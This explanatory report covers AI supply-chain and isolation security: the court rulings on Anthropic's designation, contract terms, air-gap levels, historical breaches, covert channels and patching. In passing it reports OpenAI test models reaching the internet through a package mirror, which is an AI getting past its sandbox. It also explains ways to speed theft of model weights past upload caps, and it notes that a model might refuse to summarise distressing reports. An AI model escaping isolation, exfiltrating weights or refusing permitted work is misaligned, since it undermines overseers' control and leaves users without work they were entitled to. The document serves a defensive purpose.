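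Anthropic disputed both sets of reasons. It gave the court evidence that its role ends once it has supplied the model to the department or a contractor, and that it cannot then access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. Claude Gov has a monitoring feature that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the feature cannot intervene. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving.

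The government offered no evidence against this account and backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a means of access. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage limits. Michael said he had been referring to a meeting where Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Nobody disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

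### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, as the two laws required. Lin, in California, considered a procurement law that covers the risk of "an adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly refuses a contract term, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and failed to consider milder measures. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here".

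Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Anthropic did not dispute this, and wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, that it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors.

In the second case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, steal data, maliciously add functions or "otherwise manipulate" the product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation in this sense and that the company's motive did not matter.

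The government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to a law firm's analysis (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026). The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

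The evidence about those refusals is mixed. The CDC had trouble with the commercial model, which has live filters that Claude Gov lacks, so its experience is weak evidence of how the military version behaves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. But the majority's worry doesn't depend entirely on those refusals, because a company that objects to a use can train its next model to refuse it.

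Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would count as a supply-chain risk.

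Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands regardless of what happened in California, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement.

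### Influence through training and later versions

The two courts disagreed about the law much more than about the technology. A supplier can't watch, change or stop a model running on an isolated network. But it has already decided, during training, what the model will and won't do, and it will make those decisions again for the next version. The customer can delay installing that version but doesn't control how it is trained.

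Testing before approval is the customer's main protection. If a supplier has openly trained a model to refuse certain tasks, the customer can find the refusals by trying those tasks, but a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger could pass the same tests. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing would miss a vulnerability introduced by Anthropic. Her finding was reasonable on the evidence before her, but it does not establish that such testing would catch every vulnerability. The same limit applies to every supplier's model, including open-weight ones.

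The hypothetical transport authority's language model is a milder case. The model's publisher has no contract with the authority and doesn't know it exists, so the publisher can't cut it off. But the publisher's training still affects the model's answers. For instance, the model might decline to summarise a report about a suicide on the tracks, or leave out details that staff need. The authority should include its most distressing reports in the acceptance test, because they are the most likely to trigger a refusal.

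### Losing a product at short notice

A supplier may withdraw a product because a government tells it to. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models after a US export-control directive, although the withdrawal was later reversed. Customers whose software called one of those models needed a substitute in the meantime. Someone who runs an open-weight model keeps the file even if the publisher takes down the download page.

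Governments can also order customers to stop using a product, as bans on certain camera makers do. After Trump's announcement on 27 February, the government's personnel office immediately blocked Claude, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Defense Department gave its units 180 days to stop using them. Claude itself had not changed, so a local copy would not have helped an agency ordered to stop using it.

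Hegseth had also warned at a meeting on 24 February that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. A buyer therefore can't assume that a supplier will be able to keep its promises if the government orders otherwise.

The alleged but unproven kill switches in AI chips would give suppliers the same power through hardware. For most buyers, ordinary causes of lost access matter more, such as an expired licence, a closed account, a retired model or a bankrupt cloud provider.

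### Terms to settle before signing

The transport authority has the most influence over its suppliers before it signs or renews a contract. It should settle at least these points with the camera dealer, the video software vendor and the contractor who built the search tool:

- The authority approves every update before installation. The supplier describes what each one changes and offers security fixes separately from new features, so that the authority can take the first without the second.
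- The contract names the exact version of each model and firmware image, with its hash. The authority may keep running that version for a stated number of years, including after the contract ends. For a hosted model, where freezing is up to the supplier, the contract sets a minimum notice period before the supplier changes or retires the version in use.
- Remote support is off until the authority turns it on, for a named technician, a stated task and a few hours. The technician connects through a computer that the authority controls and records, and the supplier keeps no permanent account.
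- The supplier states what data it receives, how long it keeps it, who else can see it and whether it may use it for training.
- Any limits on use are in the contract itself and do not change during its term. It also names who can grant an exception and how quickly, which Anthropic and the department had not settled.
- On leaving, the authority gets its recordings, settings and search index in a format that other products can read, along with all administrator passwords. The supplier continues the service for long enough to move, deletes its copies and confirms this in writing.
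- Each side tells the other promptly if a government order might stop the service, where the law allows it, and the contract says who pays for the replacement.

The supplier may refuse some of these terms. A large cloud company usually offers a city the same terms as everyone else, and the camera dealer can't make promises for a manufacturer it has no influence over. Where the authority can't get a term, it can sometimes choose a product that doesn't need it. For example, if the cameras record to a server in the depot and work without the maker's cloud, the exit terms for that cloud hardly matter.

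A supplier's promise also needs a technical control behind it, because the customer may never learn that the supplier has broken it. A buyer who relied on the paperwork would have missed the tunnel in Unitree's robot dogs. Ruter in Oslo is backing its stricter bus contracts with firewalls, and the transport authority can likewise enforce its own update clause by blocking its cameras' connections to the maker and installing approved firmware by hand.

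The authority can also find out what its suppliers can still do without reading any contract. It already keeps one camera on a test bench, and it could block that camera's internet connection for a month. If the camera stops recording or staff can no longer log in, the maker could use its cloud service to switch off the other 399 cameras.

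## What isolation stops, and how isolated networks have been breached

An operator can isolate a whole installation, partly or completely, just as a tester can block one camera's internet connection on a bench. Isolation prevents much data theft and remote control, but it does far less against harmful code already inside the system. Attackers have also stolen data from networks with no outside connection.

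### Five levels of isolation

Isolation is a matter of degree, and most real systems fit one of five levels:

1. With an open connection, the system can contact any address on the internet.
2. With outbound filtering, it can contact only the addresses on an approved list, such as a software vendor's update server.
3. On a separate internal network, it has no route to the internet. It can exchange data with a few named machines elsewhere in the organisation, through a firewall.
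4. With a one-way link, it connects to the outside only through a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so the receiving end has nothing to transmit with.
5. With a full air gap, only a person can carry data in or out.

A diode that points inward can bring in updates or documents while letting nothing out, which suits an organisation with secrets to keep. One that points outward can send alarms and logs to another network while letting nothing in, which suits a control system that must keep working. An operator who installs both has a two-way connection again, though a narrow one that is easier to inspect.

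Sellers use the term "air-gapped" loosely. Silode's *Air-Gapped AI*, a page from a company that builds such systems, first requires only that the network have no connection to the public internet, which a separate internal network would satisfy. It then requires isolation from every other network. AIOD's *Air-Gapped AI, Explained* uses the strict definition from the start, but says data can't leak because "no path out exists", even though USB drives have carried data out of isolated networks.

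Some isolated clouds are also called air-gapped. Microsoft has supplied US intelligence agencies with a generative AI model on a network that only the US government can reach. University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft’s Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis* describes it as air-gapped and reports that up to 10,000 people could in theory use it. James Purtilo, a computer scientist at the university, worried that a shared model might reveal one project's secrets in its answers to another. Microsoft's model can read files but does not learn from them, which should prevent leaks between projects that an air gap around the whole cloud would not stop.

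*Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the security training company SANS, treats isolation as an objective that an organisation can pursue by several means, including classified clouds. That is a sensible way to plan a system, but it means a buyer can learn little from the label "air-gapped", so the vendor has to explain what the network connects to and who else uses it.

### What each level stops

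The table gives a judgement on whether each level stops five kinds of attack, assuming that the operator has set it up correctly.

| Attack | Open connection | Outbound filtering | Separate internal network | Data diode | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials sent out | No | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, if it points inward | Yes, unless someone carries them out |
| Remote login to a camera | No | Only through the maker's cloud | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
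| Malicious code in a model file | No | Theft mostly, damage no | Theft mostly, damage no | Theft if it points inward, damage no | Theft yes, damage no |
| Backdoored model | No | Leaks mostly, wrong answers no | Leaks mostly, wrong answers no | Leaks if it points inward, wrong answers no | Leaks yes, wrong answers no |
| Supplier shutdown | No | Yes, if the supplier is off the list and the product works without it | Yes, if the product works offline | Yes, if the product works offline | Yes, if the product works offline |

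To collect stolen credentials, an attacker needs a path from the infected machine to the outside. An open internet connection provided one in both LiteLLM attacks. A filter that allows only approved sites removes nearly all such paths, but malware can still send data through an approved site that accepts uploads, as the keyv worm did with GitHub. On a separate internal network, the malware has to find another machine that can reach the internet and pass the data through it.

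Data can't leave over the network if the diode points inward, but an outward diode does let data out, so the computer that feeds it should accept only records in a fixed format, such as alarms. With a full air gap, a person has to carry the credentials out, knowingly or not. Isolation also makes the credentials less useful, because someone who can't reach the hypothetical transport authority's search server can't use its password, unless staff use the same password elsewhere.

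An outbound filter blocks the route through the maker's cloud that Xiongmai's recorders left open, but blocking direct connections from the internet to a camera takes a separate firewall rule. Putting the cameras on a separate internal network makes them unreachable from the internet, but an intruder on an office computer may still reach them if the firewall lets that computer connect.

A diode blocks remote logins whichever way it points, because logging in needs traffic in both directions. It also stops staff on the other side from adjusting the cameras. An air gap blocks remote logins too, but the authority's cameras are in stations and depots, where someone could unplug one and connect a laptop to its network cable. The laptop would then be inside the network unless the authority had set its switches to refuse unknown devices.

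Malicious code in a model file runs however the network is isolated. If the network has an open connection, the attacker can then take control, as with the imitation Qwen2 model. That attack would have failed on a well-filtered or separate network, or behind a diode. Behind an outward-pointing diode, the code can still send data but can't receive commands. At every level of isolation, including an air gap, the code can delete recordings or alter the search index, because neither requires an outside connection.

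Isolation gives only partial protection against a backdoored model. Haryati and Zychlinski's test model leaked a secret when it had access to a command line, and each step towards an air gap makes such a leak harder. But a backdoored model can give a wrong answer or fail to detect a person on the tracks without using the network, and a trigger such as a pattern on a jacket would reach it through the camera.

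Whether a supplier can shut off a product depends on where the product runs. Isolation can't protect a customer who relies on a hosted model, since the model can't be used without an internet connection. A June 2026 directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, according to SANS. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide within an afternoon, according to *What Happens If The Connection Goes Down?* (2026), by the software company Traefik.

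A product that runs on the customer's own machines may still stop when it loses contact with its supplier. Katonic, which sells AI software for isolated networks, says most AI systems expect a constant connection for licence checks, updates and calls to cloud services, and fail without it. An operator that disconnects such a system to prevent a remote shutdown would cause a shutdown itself. A network filter prevents a remote shutdown only if the supplier's address is not on the approved list. Even behind an air gap, a licence with a built-in end date will expire, and an update that staff carry in could remove a feature.

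### The case for air gaps and the case for outbound limits

Viggh and Tsagaratos argue for air-gapped AI in *Securing Intelligence*, a February 2026 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. They object to language models accessed through a cloud service because the provider can see every query, and because sensitive information can escape through training data or prompt injection, in which hostile text in a model's input makes it act against its user's wishes. They also warn that hidden biases could influence reports or executives' decisions.

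The report cites Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which make it risky to rely on foreign companies for decision support. It argues that an isolated model lets an organisation protect its information, comply with such laws and stay independent of its provider, and recommends one for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. The US Air Force's AI Accelerator sponsored the report, and the armed forces are among the organisations for which the argument is strongest.

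Most of these benefits come from moving the model onto the organisation's own machines. A local model behind an outbound filter would have kept Samsung's code inside the company. An air gap doesn't remove hidden biases, because it doesn't change the model's weights. It helps more with prompt injection, since a hostile document can still mislead the model but can't make it send data out of the network.

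Unlike a filter, an air gap doesn't depend on anyone writing the right list or on software enforcing it. With a filter, every approved address is a possible way out, and the program that handles the traffic may have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the internet through a package mirror, their isolated network's only permitted connection, according to OpenAI (2026).

A true air gap is impractical for some organisations. *So you think you can airgap?* (Edher, 2026), a talk at the security conference BSidesSF by a member of Anthropic's infrastructure and security staff, explains how the company protects its model weights without one, because its researchers work remotely on the computers that train and run the models. The weights take up terabytes, while legitimate traffic leaves at megabytes per second, so a cap on the total outgoing rate can allow normal work while making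 theft of the weights very slow.

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes and one megabyte per second is 10⁶ bytes per second:

```
10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds
10⁶ seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 11.6 days
```

During those 11.6 days the thief would use the whole allowance, so legitimate traffic would slow to a crawl and somebody would probably investigate. A more careful thief who used a tenth of the allowance would need almost four months. Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits of this kind. The essay *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calls the limit a backstop that holds even after an attacker has fully compromised the system, and also proposes compressing the model's answers before they leave. Text shrinks more than weights do, so the operator could set a lower cap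 without slowing anyone down.

The theft could take less than 11.6 days. If the cap applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls 100 machines needs less than three hours. A thief could also reduce the weights' numerical precision before sending them, and a copy a quarter of the size would take about 2.9 days. The device that enforces the cap has to be outside the servers it limits, or an intruder could turn the cap off.

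Limiting the speed of outgoing data does little to protect small secrets. If the authority has 50,000 incident reports of 4 kilobytes each, all 200 megabytes would leave in 200 seconds at the same rate of 1 megabyte per second, and a password in a tiny fraction of a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar difficulty for AI companies. A company can keep weights on secured central servers, but its technical know-how can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

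The authority's language model is public, so limiting transfer speeds to prevent theft of its weights would protect very little. A short list of approved addresses is much more useful. An air gap would also protect against flaws in the filter and mistakes in the list, which matters most for the cameras and video-analysis servers because they need outside connections least.

### Breaches by USB drive

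The best-known breach of an isolated system is Stuxnet, a worm that researchers found in 2010. It travelled on USB drives and used a flaw in Windows to run from an infected drive without anyone launching it. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* reports that most infected computers were in Iran and that the worm targeted one particular industrial control system. Stuxnet carried its instructions for sabotage with it, so it could do damage without a connection to its makers.

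Two years earlier, a worm called Agent.BTZ got into a classified US military network. *aIR-Jumper* (Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici, 2017) cites reports that a foreign intelligence agency supplied infected drives to shops near NATO's headquarters in Kabul, and that somebody plugged one into a laptop attached to US Central Command. Some researchers attribute the worm to the hacking group Turla, but others are unconvinced.

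The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known toolkit for attacking air-gapped networks and counted 17 over about 15 years. All 17 were designed for spying, attacked Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap, and at least one also had a sabotage function. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that runs programs automatically from a drive. About half could only send data out, so the attackers could not send new commands to the malware inside.

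ESET knew three of the 17 only from leaked documents and had no samples to examine. Others may be missing, because security companies find much malware through reports their products send from customers' computers, and an isolated computer sends none. According to *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), more than 25 reported malware programs have targeted highly secured and air-gapped networks.

Even with some missing from the count, 17 toolkits in 15 years is few compared with the roughly 2,500 corporate domains in the data stolen through LiteLLM in March 2026. ESET attributes all 17 to well-resourced groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. The comparison is rough because far fewer networks are air-gapped, but it suggests that isolation keeps out the many thieves who take whatever they can reach.

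ESET later described how a spying group called GoldenJackal attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, using a single drive to carry data and programs to and from an isolated computer. The group first infected a computer with internet access, which copied the malware to any drive that someone plugged in. On the isolated computer, the malware recorded details of the machine on the drive. When the drive came back to the connected computer, the malware sent those details to the attackers' server, which could send back programs to run. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, those programs ran without anyone clicking on them.

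ESET did not recover every part of the toolkit, but it infers from a similar tool that the malware first got onto the isolated computer by posing as a folder that a user would open. Between May 2022 and March 2024, GoldenJackal repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a second, entirely new toolkit. ESET considers it unusual for one group to build two such toolkits in five years.

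North Korean hackers have used the method more recently. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to APT37, a state-backed group. One tool hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts with the same names, so a user who opens a familiar document on another computer also installs the malware. A second tool uses a hidden folder, disguised as the Windows recycle bin, to carry commands in and stolen data out. Park names no isolated network that the group breached, so the tools are evidence of what it has prepared for, but not of how often it has succeeded.

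The evidence about SnakeDisk, a USB worm that IBM found in August 2025, is weaker still. Mühr and Chung, in *Mustang PandaことHive0154、更新されたToneshellバックドアと斬新なSnakeDisk USBワームを投下*, attribute it to a China-aligned group and suggest that it may be meant for the isolated systems that governments often use. But the worm runs only on computers whose public internet address is in Thailand, and an isolated computer has no public address. The worm would presumably run on a connected computer and prepare USB drives there. Its use against isolated systems remains a guess.

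In the GoldenJackal attacks, staff carried the drives to the isolated system, so the attackers never had to visit the building. The computer that prepares the drives therefore needs as much protection as the isolated system. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about US nuclear weapons laboratories. Their classified networks are air-gapped, but the data staging areas and AI training systems around them often operate in less restricted spaces.

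An insider may also help the attackers on purpose. ESET found that a few of the toolkits involved no internet-connected computer, which suggests that the attackers had a person on site. In November 2026 the Indian Air Force chief, Ashutosh Dixit, said that India's defence networks were air-gapped and that the threat now came from insiders, according to Hindustan Times.

### A ten-year breach through connected servers

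In a case from June 2026, attackers reached an isolated part of a large organisation's network without using USB drives. The incident-response company Sygnia, which named the case Operation Highland, investigated the attackers, a hacking group it calls Velvet Ant and links to China. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that the most sensitive part of the network had no direct internet connection. The attackers broke into servers that had one, moved through the organisation's other systems, and used its web servers to open connections into the isolated part.

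Once inside, the group replaced the programs that check passwords and handle remote logins on Linux servers. Some altered versions accepted a fixed password that only the attackers knew, and others recorded legitimate users' names and passwords. Sygnia found nine variants of one login component, and the oldest traces of the attackers dated from 2016. Ordinary malware scanning helped little because the altered files were standard parts of the system.

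Accounts of the case differ on how isolated the network was. *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) calls it the air-gapped network of a critical infrastructure provider, while ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes environments isolated from direct internet connectivity. The second description is more accurate, because this was a separate internal network whose servers other machines in the organisation could connect to. An air gap or a data diode would have removed the route the attackers used. An operator who had bought the network as "air-gapped" would have been misled about that route.

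Isolation also made the clean-up harder. Most of the affected servers could not download clean replacements for the altered login programs, and they ran several versions of Linux, each of which needed matching files. A mistake could have locked the administrators out of systems the organisation depended on. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the repair, then checked remote login on every server immediately after the repair.

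The transport authority's GPU servers also run Linux, so the Windows toolkits in ESET's review would not work on them, although they might work on the control-room computers. Operation Highland shows that Linux servers are no safer from an intruder who already has a path to them. The authority should list every machine that can connect to its camera network and treat each one as part of that network.

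### Signals through light, radio and heat

A machine can leak information without a cable. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that a US military cipher machine gave off a burst of radio energy each time it scrambled a letter. The laboratory's engineers then listened to an army cipher centre from across the street, about 80 feet (24 metres) away, and within hours recovered about three-quarters of its messages, according to Hindustan Times. American agencies still build their most secret rooms to prevent such leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielding against them in the measures for RAND's two highest security levels, and some of those measures may need government help.

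In more recent experiments, researchers have used malware to create such signals deliberately. Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, made a computer's memory emit radio waves by controlling when the processor wrote to it. An ordinary antenna and a software-controlled radio received 1,000 bits per second at up to 3 metres, with 2 to 4 per cent of the bits wrong. At about 100 bits per second, they could read the signal without errors at 7 metres.

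Surveillance cameras can carry signals into and out of an isolated network. Many have infrared lights for night vision, which people can't see but other cameras can. Guri and colleagues wrote malware that switched these lights on and off to send 20 bits per second from each camera to someone filming the camera from tens of metres away. To send commands in, an attacker outside flashes an infrared lamp at the camera, and malware on the network reads the flashes in the video. This worked at over 100 bits per second per camera, from hundreds of metres to kilometres away.

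*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) describes how malware can leak data from an isolated computer through a USB port that is charging a phone. Malware with administrator rights changed the port's power or device settings, and an app on the phone read the changes in its charging state as bits. This carried 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second, while changing the visible state of a USB mouse carried 1 bit per second. The earlier experiments it compares range from heat passing between neighbouring computers, at 1 to 8 bits per hour, to changes in the current on a building's power lines, at up to 1,000 bits per second.

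These rates are enough for a key but hopeless for a large model:

| What leaves | Size | Network capped at 1 MB/s | Radio from memory, 1,000 bit/s | One camera's infrared lights, 20 bit/s | USB power, 1 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | Instantly | 0.3 seconds | 13 seconds | 4 minutes |
| The authority's incident reports | 200 MB | 3 minutes | 19 days | 2.5 years | 51 years |
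| Model weights | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 250 years | 13,000 years | 250,000 years |

An attacker can multiply the data rate by using more cameras. Ten cameras would send the incident reports in about three months, if someone could film all ten for that long without being noticed.

All these methods need malware already on the isolated system, and most also need a receiver close by. The camera method also needs access to the cameras' settings, through a stolen password or a firmware flaw. ESET found no actual or suspected use of such signals in the attacks it reviewed, and advises defenders to address the methods that real attackers have used before laboratory ones.

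That makes USB drives and the machines that can reach the camera network a higher priority for the authority than infrared lights. Its cameras are still unusually well suited to the light method, because they hang in public places where a person holding up a phone attracts no attention. At stations that stay lit all night, it could switch the infrared lights off without losing anything. The cameras would still record a lamp flashing from across the street, but only malware that can already read the video could act on the signal.

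## Updating an isolated system and what isolation costs

Researchers keep finding flaws in software after an operator has disconnected it from the internet, and someone has to carry the fixes in by hand. Operators can be tempted to skip this work. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a guide for people who run industrial equipment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for the result when an operator chooses not to update a device and leaves it with known flaws.

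### Carrying an update in

A careful import goes like this:

1. A connected computer that staff use for nothing else downloads the updates and all their dependencies.
2. Staff check each file's hash and signature.
3. They scan the files for malware and set aside anything that fails.
4. They run the updates for a week in a copy of the real system.
5. They move the files across on a controlled drive or disc, or through a data diode that points inward.
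6. They install on one device, then on the rest, and keep the old version in case they need to go back.
7. They log who brought in what, when and on which drive.

If staff forget to collect a dependency, the package manager inside the isolated network can't download it, so the installation stops and may have to wait for the next import. Staff can catch missing files by building the download list from the isolated system's own SBOM and trying the installation with the network cable unplugged. The collecting computer also needs protection. The GoldenJackal group infected a connected computer, and staff then carried the malware into an isolated network.

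A hash check catches a file altered in transit if staff repeat the check on the isolated side. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, recommends checking hashes whenever files travel between organisations. The check misses a release that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, such as LiteLLM 1.107.0, which the project's own pipeline built and signed in October 2026.

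The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) tell government bodies to scan all manually imported data for malicious and active content (code inside a file, such as a macro in a document), and to quarantine whatever fails until someone has reviewed it. The active-content check is more useful for documents than for software updates, which are code anyway. For updates, the scanner has to detect the malware, and it may miss something new. The review can also fail, since a person who has released many false alarms in a row will probably release the next file too.

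The test copy is useful only while it matches the real system, down to the GPU driver and the camera firmware. It should hold no real passwords, because it may be the first machine to run something malicious. A week of testing is too short to expose code like the Keenadu backdoor, which waited two and a half months before fetching its modules. But other people are running the same release during that week, so if staff check again for reported problems just before installing, the test also serves as the waiting period for new releases and adds no further delay.

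A removable drive is the cheapest way to move files across the air gap, but it can carry data in both directions. NIST advises using only drives the organisation owns, labelling them, keeping them locked away, and limiting them to named people and purposes. Staff should scan each drive before and after use, reformat it before it goes to another environment, and write-protect it when the isolated machine only has to read it. A disc is safer still if the isolated machine cannot write to discs. Firmware fits easily on one disc, but a 30 GB language model would take seven ordinary DVDs.

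A diode removes the need for the drive, but the NCSC points out that it controls only the direction of the data, so a malicious file can pass through as easily as a harmless one. If software on the protected side then opens the file to make it safe, a flaw in that software can let the attacker in. The agency therefore expects high-security imports to use hardware that checks the structure of the data before any software reads it. This check suits short records with fixed fields, but a firmware image is one large compiled file, so its signature and the test copy matter more.

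The NCSC has been rewriting its advice on such transfers. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against relying on a single appliance to remove the risk of the crossing, and is aimed at organisations that expect targeted attacks using unreported flaws. The agency is retiring its original patterns for importing and exporting data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, so a contractor who proposes one is working from old advice.

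Installation needs supervision because security teams sometimes switch off alerts during maintenance to avoid false alarms. The NCSC warns that an attacker can go unnoticed during that period and recommends confirming that the maintenance is genuine.

The log should record the user, the computer, the time, the drive's serial number and each file's hash, which lets staff find a release that later turns out to be bad. The log can't show drives that nobody declared. NIST recommends an automatic alert whenever someone inserts a drive, and an alert with no matching log entry is worth investigating.

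### How late the fixes arrive

With a monthly import, a fix that appears at a random moment waits 15 days on average for the next collection. Seven days of testing bring the average to 30/2 + 7 = 22 days. The longest delay is 37 days, for a fix that came out just after a collection. Other schedules work out as follows:

| Import | Testing | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 7 days | 22 days | 37 days |
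| Weekly | 7 days | 10.5 days | 14 days |
| Weekly | 2 days | 5.5 days | 9 days |
| On demand, for urgent fixes | 1 day | About 2 days | Depends on who is on call |

Many connected organisations fix flaws no faster than isolated ones. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security-testing company Synack took 38 days on average to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before. The comparison is rough because some of those flaws were probably in the customers' own websites, for which no supplier issues patches.

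Attackers can be much quicker. The security company VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws whose exploitation first came to light in the first half of 2026. In 116 cases the evidence dated from the day the flaw's CVE number was published or earlier, and in another 75 it followed within 31 days. A fix that arrives on day 22 would therefore have been too late for between 23 and 39 per cent of the flaws. The days are counted from the CVE's publication, which may not be the day the fix came out. The median time to exploitation has fallen from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

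Those 495 are a small part of what a scanner reports. Recorded vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), compared with 48,244 in all of 2025. VulnCheck puts newly exploited flaws at 1.4 per cent of newly recorded ones in the first half of the year. At that rate, about 14 of every 1,000 new flaws are exploited, roughly five of them within a month. The percentage will probably rise for this year's flaws, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication.

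Staff who import by hand can't treat 100,000 flaws alike, so they need a rule for what goes first. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer low-risk ones. According to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can the internet reach the system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
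- Can an attacker automate the attack completely?
- Does it give full control?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the deadline is three days. For lower risks, it is two weeks or two months. The answer to the first question is always no for an air-gapped camera, so the three-day deadline never applies to it. A 22-day average would still miss the two-week deadlines. The order binds only federal agencies, but a city can ask the same questions.

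### Whether the delay matters

The security company Rapid7 found that 62 per cent of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 needed no stolen password and no click from a victim, so attackers only had to connect to the vulnerable system. An air gap prevents outsiders from connecting, so updating late adds little risk from these flaws. The other 38 per cent needed some help from a user, and people on an isolated network still open files that colleagues bring in.

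Delayed fixes are most dangerous once an intruder is inside. The oldest traces of the attackers in Operation Highland were ten years old, and an intruder who stays that long can try every unpatched flaw. The 2017 Hikvision login bypass would still work on any affected isolated camera that nobody had updated since.

A uniform monthly schedule is therefore too slow for some parts and needlessly quick for others. Programs that open incoming files, such as the video decoder, model loader and malware scanner, should get patches urgently because hostile content can reach them through the gap. The firewall and the collecting computer also need urgent patches, but they face outward, so their patches don't have to be imported. VulnCheck found that attackers heavily target firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, and the NCSC wants their firmware updated routinely. A flaw in a camera's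 web page can wait for the monthly import if only a few control-room computers can open that page.

### Hardware, weaker models and lost help

An organisation that gives up a hosted model has to buy the machines to run its own. The model's weights have to fit in GPU memory. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes 400 GB, so it needs at least five 96 GB GPUs, while a model with 30 billion weights fits on one. If each GPU costs $10,000, the GPUs cost $50,000 for the larger model and $10,000 for the smaller one, excluding the rest of the server.

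*Design and Evaluation of a Secure Air-Gapped LLM-Based Intelligence Analysis Framework* describes a model in the 400-billion-parameter class that runs entirely offline. Requiring the model to answer from retrieved documents cut its rate of made-up content from 38.7 to 12.2 per cent, and the paper concludes that this grounding did more for reliability than size alone. A city searching its own incident reports should probably improve its index before it buys four more GPUs to run a larger model. Even at 12.2 per cent, staff would still have to check answers against the originals.

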